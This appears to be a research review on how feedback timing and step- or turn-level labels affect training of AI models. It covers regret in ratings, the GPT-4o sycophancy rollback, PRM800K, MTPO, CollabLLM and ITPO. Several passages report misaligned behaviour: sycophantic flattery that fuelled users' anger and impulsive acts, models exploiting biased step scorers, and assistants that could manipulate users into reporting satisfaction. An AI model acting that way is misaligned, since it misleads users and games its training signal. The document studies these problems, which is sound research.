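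The tests before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' positive reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

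In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second post, OpenAI said it would change its release process by adding tests for sycophancy, letting volunteers try some models early, and allowing concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when the user tests looked good.

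OpenAI reported in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that by August it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it didn't explain those measures in detail. It pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT helped them, since people may also come back for the flattery. OpenAI also notes that people often spend less time with ChatGPT when it has worked.

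This episode is weaker evidence of regret than the shopping experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, and its posts contain no later ratings from the same users. But the labels came from real people rating individual ChatGPT responses, and the company had to withdraw a model that its test users had liked.

### What immediate ratings are still good for

OpenAI still describes thumbs ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That seems right, and it suggests that developers should treat thumbs-up and thumbs-down differently. A user who is unhappy straight away has usually noticed a problem, such as a wrong answer or an ignored instruction, while a happy user may not have checked the answer yet. Complaints about justified refusals, which Peng and colleagues had to correct in their data, are an important exception.

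Immediate ratings can also track real benefit when the assistant is honest. In the shopping experiment, people's immediate ratings of the chatbot trained on hindsight labels rose and fell with what they got from the visit. Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship when similar people answered the same question about the chatbot trained on immediate labels. A developer who has checked that ratings track benefit for today's model therefore can't assume they still will after training the next model to maximise them. Ratings would be even less reliable for models that learn to influence their users.

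### Asking the same users again

The most direct test is to ask real users to rate the same conversation twice. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension to collect both ratings for conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. After a conversation about a topic such as travel, shopping or homework, the extension prompts the user to rate it. If the user later opens an email on the same topic with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation, the extension shows the old conversation and prompts the user to rate it again.

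Eight people used the extension for two weeks. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Most of the changes were for the worse. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed. But another participant raised the relevance and accuracy ratings of a conversation about a school project after reading several papers on the subject.

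This is too little data to show how common regret is. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). With five qualities tested, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about a fifth of the time if the tests were independent. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were decreases, but the result was not significant (p = 0.068), probably because the researchers compared each person's average ratings and only a few people had changed theirs.

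Consequences also can't explain every change in ratings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, repeated comparisons three days apart showed that people often change their ratings when nothing has happened. Taking part in the study may also have made participants stricter. One said that the repeated questions had drawn attention to how readily the assistant agreed. A matching email doesn't prove that the user had acted on the advice. A control group that rated the same conversations again at a random time would help separate these effects from real hindsight.

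Immediate ratings can't replace questions about consequences, even when they're collected over a longer period. The largest experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The topics involved possibly unwise choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical support could do some harm.

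Users of the sycophantic assistant consistently found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did. But over the three weeks, they reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The effect is small, and the researchers had planned the measure only as exploratory. Still, session ratings would not have revealed it. Because a user who feels a little less satisfied with friends is unlikely to blame a chatbot, even asking users whether they regretted the conversations might not have revealed it.

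Delayed ratings can also make advice look better than it was. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% of all participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

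Three-quarters of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice. They rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. This is weak evidence that the advice worked, because the hobby group showed the same one-point difference between people who had followed a suggestion and people who hadn't, and overall well-being at the follow-up was no better among those who had received personal advice. Perhaps following any suggestion helps a little, or people who follow suggestions are more inclined to report that things have improved.

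The immediate measurements were also misleading. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. A developer who relied on people's mood at the end of the conversation would have rated the personal conversations lower because of an effect that didn't last. The follow-up was enough to correct that error, but a control group was needed to show that the apparent benefit of following personal advice was not specific to such advice.

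## What did step-by-step human labels achieve in mathematics, and does it carry over?

Researchers have used mathematics to compare process supervision (feedback on each step of a solution) with outcome supervision (feedback on the final answer only) because software can check a final answer at once, whereas the consequences of advice often take weeks to appear. A step in a solution is the closest thing in mathematics to a turn in a conversation.

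### School problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a language model at DeepMind on school word problems. One version imitated step-by-step solutions that people had written. Another was given only five worked examples and then learned from answers alone, through several rounds of generating 96 solutions to each problem and training on those with the right answer.

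In the test, each version again wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers then either took the most common answer or used a reward model's scores to choose one. They trained one reward model to predict whether the final answer would be right and another on human verdicts about each step. People also looked for wrong steps in the solutions that had right answers.

| Model learned from | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
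|---|---|---|---|
| Written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Answers only | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The model that learned from answers alone got nearly as many problems right, but more often through faulty reasoning. In one case it correctly worked out that someone used six face masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled the six to get the right total for two days.

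These results are weaker evidence about human judgment than they seem. The large differences in wrong steps are between a model that copied human-written solutions and one that didn't. Only the last row uses human verdicts on steps, and its improvement over the row above is well within the noise. The 4.4%, for example, becomes 0.6% if both raters had to find a fault and 8.3% if one was enough. The test also put the human labels at a disadvantage, because they covered only 1,560 solutions, while the answer-trained reward model learned from several hundred thousand.

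That reward model had apparently learned to check steps, although it was trained on final-answer labels. Its scores matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. When they used the scores to train the answers-only model, the share of solutions with a wrong step, among those that reached the right answer, fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

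### 800,000 labels

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more human labels, on harder problems from the MATH collection. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. They trained a reward model on these labels and had it pick the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems. It picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. It beat a reward model trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

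The researchers also tried both reward models on recent exams that GPT-4 couldn't have seen in training, with 100 solutions to choose from.

| Exam | Questions | Most common answer | Answer-trained reward model | Step-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics contests) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
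| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

So the benefit did carry over to chemistry and physics, though these questions also have one right answer.

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the comparison was uneven. To make it fairer, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels. Step labels produced better reward models at every amount of data. However, these labels came from the large step-trained reward model, because human labels would have cost too much. The experiment therefore shows the value of step labels from a consistent machine, and human labels might have worked less well.

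Lightman and colleagues explain the advantage by credit assignment. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake, so a model learns very little from being told that a solution failed and much more from being told where. They think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference because a few step labels help about as much as many answer labels. That seems plausible and fits the results of the small-model experiment. However, Lightman and colleagues used their scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

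### How people marked the steps

A step is a line of the solution. OpenAI's labellers marked each line positive, neutral or negative, but Lightman and colleagues define neutral differently in the main text and in the labelling instructions. In the main text, neutral is for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. In the instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, a positive step also makes progress, and every other step is negative. The difference hardly affected the result, since counting neutral steps as positive gave the 78.2% and counting them as negative gave 77.4%.

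At first, labellers marked several alternatives for each next step and could write their own step only if all the alternatives were negative. The solution then continued from a randomly selected positive step, or from a neutral one if there was none. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made no progress. For about 95% of the dataset, labellers instead read a finished solution and stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues argue that this adds little work, since anyone judging a solution without an easy way to check the answer must look for the first mistake anyway.

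Both teams were strict about who could label. OpenAI's labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers also hid more test questions in later batches and removed people whose work had got worse. At DeepMind, only 21 of 91 candidates passed the entry test. The researchers later discarded the work of four of these labellers, about a fifth of the training labels, because the four disagreed too often with others.

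After this filtering, DeepMind's raters agreed very closely about which step was the first wrong one, with a kappa of 0.915. But when they judged whether the reasoning was sound in solutions that had reached the right answer, kappa was only 0.34. They gave the same verdict on 87% of these solutions, mostly because they seldom found anything wrong. If both raters found fault equally often, each did so in about 11% of solutions, and when one found a fault, the other did too only about 40% of the time. Uesato and colleagues say that a failed solution usually contains a clear blunder, while the faults behind a right answer are subtler. An automatic answer check can't catch those subtler faults, so human labels would be most useful there.

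### Are step labels necessary in theory?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, if the data cover the relevant situations well enough, learning from outcomes needs at most a polynomial factor (in the number of steps) more data than learning from steps.

Their method looks for step scores that add up to the known total of each attempt, then treats them as if someone had labelled the steps. It may overrate one step and underrate another by the same amount without changing the total. Such errors are easier to detect when different attempts pass through the same situation. Suppose openings A and B lead to the same position, from which endings Y and Z are possible. If A–Y scores 5, A–Z scores 7 and B–Y scores 6, then Z is worth two points more than Y, so B–Z must score 8 even though nobody has tried it.

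To estimate the value of a new way of behaving to within an error ε, the number of attempts needed is at most about

n ≈ H³ × C × log(|R| / δ) / ε²

where H is the number of steps, |R| is the number of scoring rules under consideration, and δ is the accepted risk of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new behaviour takes some step in some situation and how often the old data contain it. If the old assistant asked where the flat is in 1% of conversations and the new one would ask in half of them, C is at least 50.

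The theorem doesn't contradict Lightman and colleagues. H³ is 1,000 for a ten-step solution, so "up to polynomial factors" allows a difference that would matter a great deal to anyone paying for data. Under its assumptions, the theorem does rule out a disadvantage that grows exponentially with length.

Those assumptions fit conversation badly. The proof requires different attempts to reach the same situation, and it requires the total to be a sum of scores that depend only on the situation and the step taken. Almost any result fits that form if the situation is defined as the entire conversation so far, but then two conversations that differ by a word can never reach the same situation afterwards. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for language models that treat all the preceding text as the situation. With that definition, coverage has to hold for complete conversations. If a new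 assistant is twice as likely as the old one to give its preferred reply at each of ten turns, C reaches 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Step labels have the same problem because learning from them also depends on coverage.

The theorem also applies only to data collected beforehand. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) covers learners that gather data as they go. Outcomes are often enough for these learners too, but the paper gives a two-step problem where learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts than learning from steps. Both papers assume that step labels are right on average, which is optimistic for human raters.

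### What happened after PRM800K

Human step labels are expensive, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes them as a foundation now often used to test or start off cheaper methods. The main cheaper method has a model finish the solution many times from a given step. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), the steps so far count as correct if any of these attempts reaches the right answer. To find the first error, the method starts in the middle of the solution and repeatedly halves the part where the error must be. For a 16-step solution, with eight attempts from each step checked, this takes about 32 attempts instead of the 128 needed to check every step.

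A human label records whether a step is correct, while a machine label measures whether the solution can still succeed after it. The two can differ because a model can recover from a wrong step. In a conversation, the human label corresponds to judging whether a reply is good in itself, and the machine label is closer to judging whether it helps reach the goal.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared reward models trained on human labels with models trained on machine labels. Human labels were best for locating errors, even though there were fewer of them, and worst for picking the best of eight solutions. Machine labels showed the opposite pattern. The training sets also differed in other ways, but this is the result we would expect if each kind of label works best for the task closest to what it measures.

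Jia and colleagues proved that a step's advantage, the change it makes to the expected result, is safe to use as a reward. Machine labels estimate the expected result itself. Using that as a reward can train the wrong behaviour, because adding it up over several steps counts the same success more than once.

Meanwhile, developers found that models could learn to reason well from checkable answers alone, as DeepSeek-R1 did in 2025. *VeriGate* (2026) gives the usual reason for preferring this method, which is that a trustworthy answer check is hard to cheat, while a learned step scorer can be biased and a model can learn to exploit it. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that step scores may reward fluent but wrong solutions. The scores helped when training used them only to compare solutions within limits set by the final answer.

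Step scorers are still improving, though, and recent ones need few or no human labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read a solution, reason about it, and judge every step and the final answer. They rewarded only the verdict on the final answer, but the step verdicts improved too, presumably because checking the steps is a good way to judge the answer. The table shows scores on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none.

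| Step judge | Source of its training labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Repeated attempts to finish the solution | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step labels from PRM800K | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Repeated attempts and a stronger model's verdicts | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | No special training | 79.4 |
| Fan and colleagues' model (4 billion parameters) | 3,200 solutions marked right or wrong | 85.2 |
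| o1-mini | No special training | 87.9 |

Only the first two rows use the same underlying model, and in those the human labels give much better results. The rest of the table suggests that a model's ability to reason now matters more than who labelled the steps. However, outcome training risks teaching the model a shortcut. This probably happened to one older model that Fan and colleagues tried, which got better at predicting which answers were wrong but worse at judging steps.

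### From steps to turns

A rater can check a mathematical step against the lines above it, but whether the assistant should answer the tenant or first ask where the flat is depends on things outside the conversation. DeepMind's mathematics raters also saw a reference solution, and OpenAI's saw the correct final answer. Since most of the solutions OpenAI's raters labelled were wrong, they usually knew there was a mistake to find. The students who searched failed agent runs also knew this, but they still often disagreed.

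The goal of a mathematics problem is fixed, so a mistake stays a mistake until somebody undoes it. This justifies OpenAI's rule that labellers stop at the first error. But in the conversation about the Giants score, a labeller following that rule would have stopped before the voice assistant corrected itself.

Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82, and if one of them falls to 0.3, the product drops to 0.25. Using the lowest step score instead changed the share of problems solved by less than one percentage point, but in Komma and colleagues' conversations, the rule for combining scores made a large difference.

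In mathematics, the goal is fixed and checkable, so good steps and good results tend to go together. Uesato and colleagues expect this link to be weaker in other domains, where bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant can manipulate a user into reporting satisfaction. Training on outcomes is then less likely to produce good turns, which could make turn labels more valuable in conversation than step labels are in mathematics. But raters would have to notice what is wrong with a turn that left the user happy, much like finding a faulty step in a solution that reaches the right answer. Even carefully selected raters agreed poorly on such solutions.

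Finally, a solution has one author, while a conversation has a second person who reacts. Software can finish a solution a hundred times from the fifth step, but to do the same from the fifth turn of the tenant's conversation, it would need the tenant to respond anew each time. Developers can simulate users to compute turn credit, but the labels are then only as good as the simulation. Choosing among many candidates carries over more easily, since an assistant can draft several replies and send one, though it has to choose before seeing how the user reacts.

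Locating a mistake should teach a model more than reporting a failure wherever raters can locate the mistake reliably, not just in mathematics. But the size of the gain may differ in other fields. OpenAI wrote in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) that it was unknown how far the results would generalise beyond mathematics, and the evidence since then gives little reason to assume that they extend to open-ended conversation.

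### Turns that someone can check

Some turns resemble mathematical steps in being either right or wrong. For example, the law either sets a thirty-day deadline or doesn't, and an assistant that says it has changed a booking either has or hasn't. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently labelled every step taken by agents that use tools. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps (kappa 0.767), although open-ended research and customer-service tasks were more ambiguous.

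Agreement can vary widely within a single task. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of systems that search for information before answering, and compared its labels with those of frontier models. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, which was judged on whether each passage added anything new and useful. All of these labels came from models, so people might agree more or less often. But the order fits the human results, in which agreement was highest on faults that raters could check against the record.

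For some tool calls, a developer doesn't need a rater. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes automatic checks on whether each operation has the declared form, such as whether it received the right type of input. A booking request can pass these checks and still be for the wrong day, so its content needs a separate check against the user's instructions.

Checks like these also cover only what the assistant did. If it never asks where the flat is, the transcript may contain no false statement or failed tool call to mark. Fan and colleagues give missing actions as one reason their training helped less with agents than with mathematics. On AgentProcessBench, the training raised their best model's success at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

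## Which labels train a better conversational assistant?

Most turns in a conversation have no automatic check, so developers have to get their training labels some other way. They have three main designs to choose from:

- Choices at each turn: a person picks one of two draft replies, the conversation continues from there, and a reward model trained on the choices guides the assistant's training.
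- Choices between whole conversations: the assistant holds two complete conversations that begin with the same request, and someone says which went better. The training method then has to work out which replies deserve the credit.
- Computed turn credit: nobody rates the turns. Software scores how a conversation ended, then estimates each reply's contribution, either by simulating what would follow it or by learning from many finished conversations.

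Most published comparisons favour designs that take the rest of the conversation into account. But nearly all of these comparisons used language models as the users, the raters or both.

### One verdict for ten replies

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue for judging complete conversations because only these show whether the user reached the goal. They also think preferences between single turns can mislead training, since later turns can completely change how good a reply was. One of their examples is a seller who opens with too high a price, which looks bad on its own but may be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale.

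The difficulty is that one verdict has to cover ten or more replies. Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), spreads it over the turns as follows:

1. The current assistant holds two conversations from the same starting point.
2. A preference model, trained beforehand on comparisons of finished conversations, estimates how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other.
3. A value model learns to predict this probability while a conversation is still going on.
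4. Training makes a reply more likely if it raised the predicted chance of winning, and less likely if it lowered it.

A reply's credit is therefore an advantage, measured in chances of winning:

credit = chance of winning after the reply − chance of winning before it

The assistant competes against itself, so its chance of winning starts at 50%. If asking the tenant where the flat is raises that chance to 60%, and guessing a deadline then lowers it to 45%, the question gets a credit of +0.10 and the guess gets −0.15. The competing conversation also starts from the beginning, so a reply has to lead to a better result than conversations that may have gone differently from the first turn onwards. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

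MTPO looks for an assistant that no other assistant would beat more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. It does this without converting preferences into Bradley-Terry scores. This matters if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can reproduce that pattern. Shani and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the algorithm reaches the equilibrium.

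### Lessons taught by a model to a model

To test MTPO, Shani and colleagues had Google's Gemini write lessons in which a teacher explains a topic, such as photosynthesis or the Cold War, to a student. The student prefers a certain way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on activities, and may become anxious or rude if taught another way. The teacher has to work out what the student prefers. The researchers trained small models to play both parts, then trained the teacher further with different labels.

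Despite the paper's title, Gemini supplied all the labels. For whole-conversation labels, it compared two finished lessons. For turn-level labels, it compared two possible replies and predicted which would lead to a better lesson. Gemini also judged the final teachers, with 1,000 lessons for each comparison. The table shows how often it chose the first teacher named.

| Comparison | Smaller teacher (770 million parameters) | Larger teacher (3 billion) |
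|---|---|---|
| Standard method with whole-conversation labels, against standard method with turn labels | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO, against standard method with turn labels | 72% | At least 93% |
| MTPO, against standard method with whole-conversation labels | 71% | 86% |

The first row comes closest to isolating the effect of the labels, because the algorithm also changes in the other two. In that row, whole-conversation labels helped the smaller teacher slightly and the larger one a lot.

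The test favoured whole-conversation labels because Gemini judged the teachers by the same method it had used to produce those labels. A lesson that Gemini judged better also wasn't necessarily one where the student learned more, since its instructions listed qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", such as clarity and room for questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well training on outcomes would work.

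Shani and colleagues also made turn labels by continuing the lesson to its end after each of the two replies and comparing the finished lessons. The teacher trained on these labels won only 48.5% of comparisons against the one trained on predictions of what would follow, as judged by a smaller model. One reason they give is that an estimate of a reply's value goes out of date once training changes how the teacher continues the lesson. Recomputing the continuations during training would avoid this problem but require more computation.

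In a second test, a model played a car dealer who tried to sell at the highest price. Training on comparisons between whole sales conversations gave an average score of 57.1, against 58.4 for training on the price itself. The comparisons seem to have lost little information, but a formula generated them from the prices, so they had none of a human rater's mistakes or preferences.

The car dealer example also shows that an outcome label may not measure what the user wants, because the customer pays more when the assistant succeeds. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) reports gains in both emotional support and persuasion, but only the first is clearly an improvement for the person talking to the assistant. Its method raised a combined score for emotional support from 0.582 to 0.624, mainly by leading to more feasible plans of action. In persuasion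 dialogues, it raised the share of people who committed to donate from 43% to 46%.

### Simulating what comes next

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, calculate a value for every reply by simulating how the conversation continues. After the assistant drafts a reply, a language model playing the user answers it, the assistant responds, and so on for a few turns. Software scores the result, and the process repeats to give an average:

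value of a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success + engagement − length penalty)

The simulated user has a goal that the assistant can't see, such as a target article. Task success is measured by how closely the final draft matches that article for writing, whether the program works for coding, and whether the answer is right for mathematics. Another language model scores engagement from 0 to 1. The length penalty, which is at most 1, discourages the assistant from making users read more than they need to.

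Suppose the simulation runs three times after each of two replies to the tenant. After the question about where the flat is, the conversations score 1.2, 1.2 and 0.3, with the low score because one simulated tenant gives a vague answer. After the letter with the guessed deadline, they score 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, with the high score because the guess happens to be right once. The question averages 0.9 and the letter 0.6, so training favours the question.

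In one of the real cases, a user wanted a program to split a text file into words. One reply supplied a finished program but made several choices the user hadn't requested, such as converting everything to lower case. The other asked what the user needed. A language model that rated immediate helpfulness scored the finished program higher. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, since the program was wrong and the question contained no program. The question received a much higher value when the scoring looked two or three turns ahead.

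Wu and colleagues then compared assistants trained with and without this look-ahead on document editing. The three immediate rewards they tried were helpfulness, task success, and task success combined with engagement and length. All three led to worse documents, longer conversations and less engagement than rewards that looked one to three turns ahead. Looking two turns ahead gave the best balance between benefit and computation. The comparison with the combined immediate reward is especially useful because the scoring formula is the same and only the distance simulated ahead differs. But software produced the immediate rewards too, so the experiment doesn't show how human turn labels would have done.

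The next table compares the best overall version of CollabLLM with Llama-3.1-8B, the model it started from, and with Llama-3.1-8B instructed to ask questions.

| Test with simulated users | Original Llama | Llama told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document's similarity to the target | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
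| Engagement when editing documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The reported 18.5% average gain in task performance is relative to the better of the two untrained versions. In absolute terms, CollabLLM gained only two to four points on each task. Engagement rose much more, but training had directly rewarded high engagement ratings from one language model, and another language model gave the test scores. CollabLLM may partly have learned to produce what such judges rate highly.

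Training also made the model ask more questions in general. On a set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original Llama. But it also failed to answer directly in 28% of the clear cases, up from 10%. Whether users would welcome this depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. A tenant about to send a legal letter would probably mind an unnecessary question less than someone who wants a synonym.

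### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with people. They asked 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, but did not tell the workers which one. The workers first answered a few questions about their topic so that they had a rough idea of what they wanted. They then talked to the assistant for at least eight turns and rated the interaction so far from 1 to 10 every three turns. At the end they rated the document and the whole interaction on the same scale.

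The researchers report that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original Llama. The 17.6% matches the gap between the 56.9% of CollabLLM users who rated their document "very good" (9 or 10) and the 39.3% of Llama users who did, so it probably isn't a rise in the average rating. These percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people, which gives the gap a margin of error of about 18 points either way. People probably preferred the documents they wrote with CollabLLM, but the benefit could be small. The gap was slightly larger for engagement, with 63.8% of CollabLLM users and 42.6% of Llama users finding their model highly engaging.

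Conversations took about 28 minutes on average, so a 10.4% saving is roughly three minutes. Compared with the Llama told to ask questions, CollabLLM saved 15.6%. One person complained that this Llama kept asking the same things. CollabLLM seems to have learned something about when a question is useful, although one of its users also had to repeat information.

Ratings collected during a conversation can show roughly when an assistant begins to disappoint, which a final rating can't. Between the sixth and ninth turns, ratings fell for the original Llama and rose for the other two assistants. A developer who stopped collecting ratings after six turns would have missed the decline. Each rating covers the whole conversation up to that point, so it can't show which reply is responsible. These ratings take little extra effort to collect, because the person is already in the conversation and knows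 what has happened.

This is the best evidence that computed turn credit can produce an assistant that people like, but it doesn't show that computed credit beats human turn labels, because no group used an assistant given the same amount of extra training on human turn choices. The participants also gave all their ratings during the session. Someone pleased with a personal statement might have rated it differently after an application failed.

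### Learning each turn's share of the result

Simulating several futures for every reply takes a lot of computation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, avoid this by learning turn scores from the outcomes of finished conversations. Their method, ITPO, starts with two copies of the assistant. One stays fixed, and the other becomes a scorer. A turn's score is the sum, over the words in the reply, of

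β × log [ P(word, according to the scorer) / P(word, according to the fixed copy) ]

where β sets the scale. Training adjusts the scorer until the turn scores of successful conversations add up to a high total and those of failed conversations to a low one. If conversations in which the assistant asks an early question tend to succeed, the scorer assigns more probability to such questions, and they earn higher scores. Nobody has to label a turn.

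The scores for individual words fluctuated a lot during training, but their sums over whole turns soon settled. The scale of the sums still drifted, so a second version converts them into shares of the result:

turn's reward = outcome × exp(score / η) / (sum of exp(score / η) over all turns)

If three turns have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and an outcome of 0.8 is divided among them with η = 1, they receive about 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. When η is very small, nearly all of the outcome goes to the highest-scoring turn, and the shares become almost equal as η gets very large.

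Under this formula, every turn in a successful conversation gets a positive share, even one that did harm, while every turn in a complete failure gets zero. Training depends on how a turn's reward compares with others. Two of the three training algorithms that Wang and colleagues tried compare it with the reward for the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task. But by the third turn, one simulated patient may have described the symptoms and another may not, so the replies are answering different messages.

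Wang and colleagues trained a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, to tutor students in mathematics, write documents and advise patients. A larger model simulated the users. The table shows task scores out of 100 for one training algorithm and four ways of assigning credit.

| How training assigned credit | Mathematics | Documents | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full result to every turn | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
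| Random shares | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Shares chosen by a language model | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Shares learned from outcomes | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

The random shares, which serve as a control, did about as well as giving every turn the full result. This suggests that the learned shares helped because of what they had learned, not just because they split the reward. With another common training algorithm, the learned shares still had a clear lead in medical diagnosis, but they beat the language model's shares by at most half a point on the other two tasks.

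The paper's larger headline figures, such as a 34.4% improvement in mathematics, include a bonus for using fewer words. Accuracy alone rose by 3.4 percentage points, or 12% in relative terms.

To see whether the learned scores made sense, three experts chose the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations and settled disagreements by discussion. The learned shares matched 48 of these 64 choices, and the version without shares matched 47. Random guessing would match about 16. Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had not learned from the outcomes, matched 58.

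It isn't clear how high this number should be. The experts judged the quality of each reply, while the scorer was supposed to learn how much each reply contributed to the result. If people are poor at telling which turn caused a result, a perfect scorer would sometimes disagree with them. A better check would be to replace the highest-scoring turn with an ordinary reply, continue the conversation from there many times, and measure how much the success rate falls.

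### When the whole result isn't enough

Giving every turn the same credit works especially badly when software could have checked the individual steps. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, trained an agent to answer questions after one search of Wikipedia. The agent earned points if the search ran properly, if the results contained the answer, and for its final answer. It gave exactly the right answer 50% of the time when training credited the search and the answer separately, compared with 20% to 30% for methods that gave the whole attempt one shared credit.

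One of those weaker methods also used the points for the search, but added them to the points for the answer and spread the total over the entire attempt. Step labels therefore aren't enough if the training method mixes them together. However, software can immediately check whether a search in this task found the answer, but not whether a comforting reply was what someone needed.

Emotional support is a difficult case because each reply changes the state the user is in. *MICA* (2026), a method first released under the name MAPO, combines immediate feedback on a turn with an estimate of how the rest of the conversation goes:

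credit = α × long-term credit + β × immediate credit

*MICA* argues that one score for a whole conversation gives too little information about individual replies, but that replies can't be compared directly when the users they respond to are in different states. It mixes immediate credit for each reply with long-term credit, which discourages replies that seem helpful at the time but end the conversation too early or unsettle the user. The mixture gave better overall results than either kind of credit alone. On a test of long conversations, a moderate mixing weight (α) worked best.

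Scores on two single-turn tests of emotional intelligence hardly changed as α varied, so a developer who relied on such tests could have concluded that the choice of credit made no difference. *Listening to the Echo* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which is also about emotional support, argues that scores defined by experts carry too little information. Its method uses the user's reactions as well, as both numbers and words.

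### Human labels at both levels

*InterMT* is unusual in having human labels for both single turns and whole conversations. Its conversations mix text and pictures. For example, a user might ask for a drawing of a vase and then ask to have the vase moved. Language models with image tools wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns, and people supplied 32,459 sets of preferences across the two levels.

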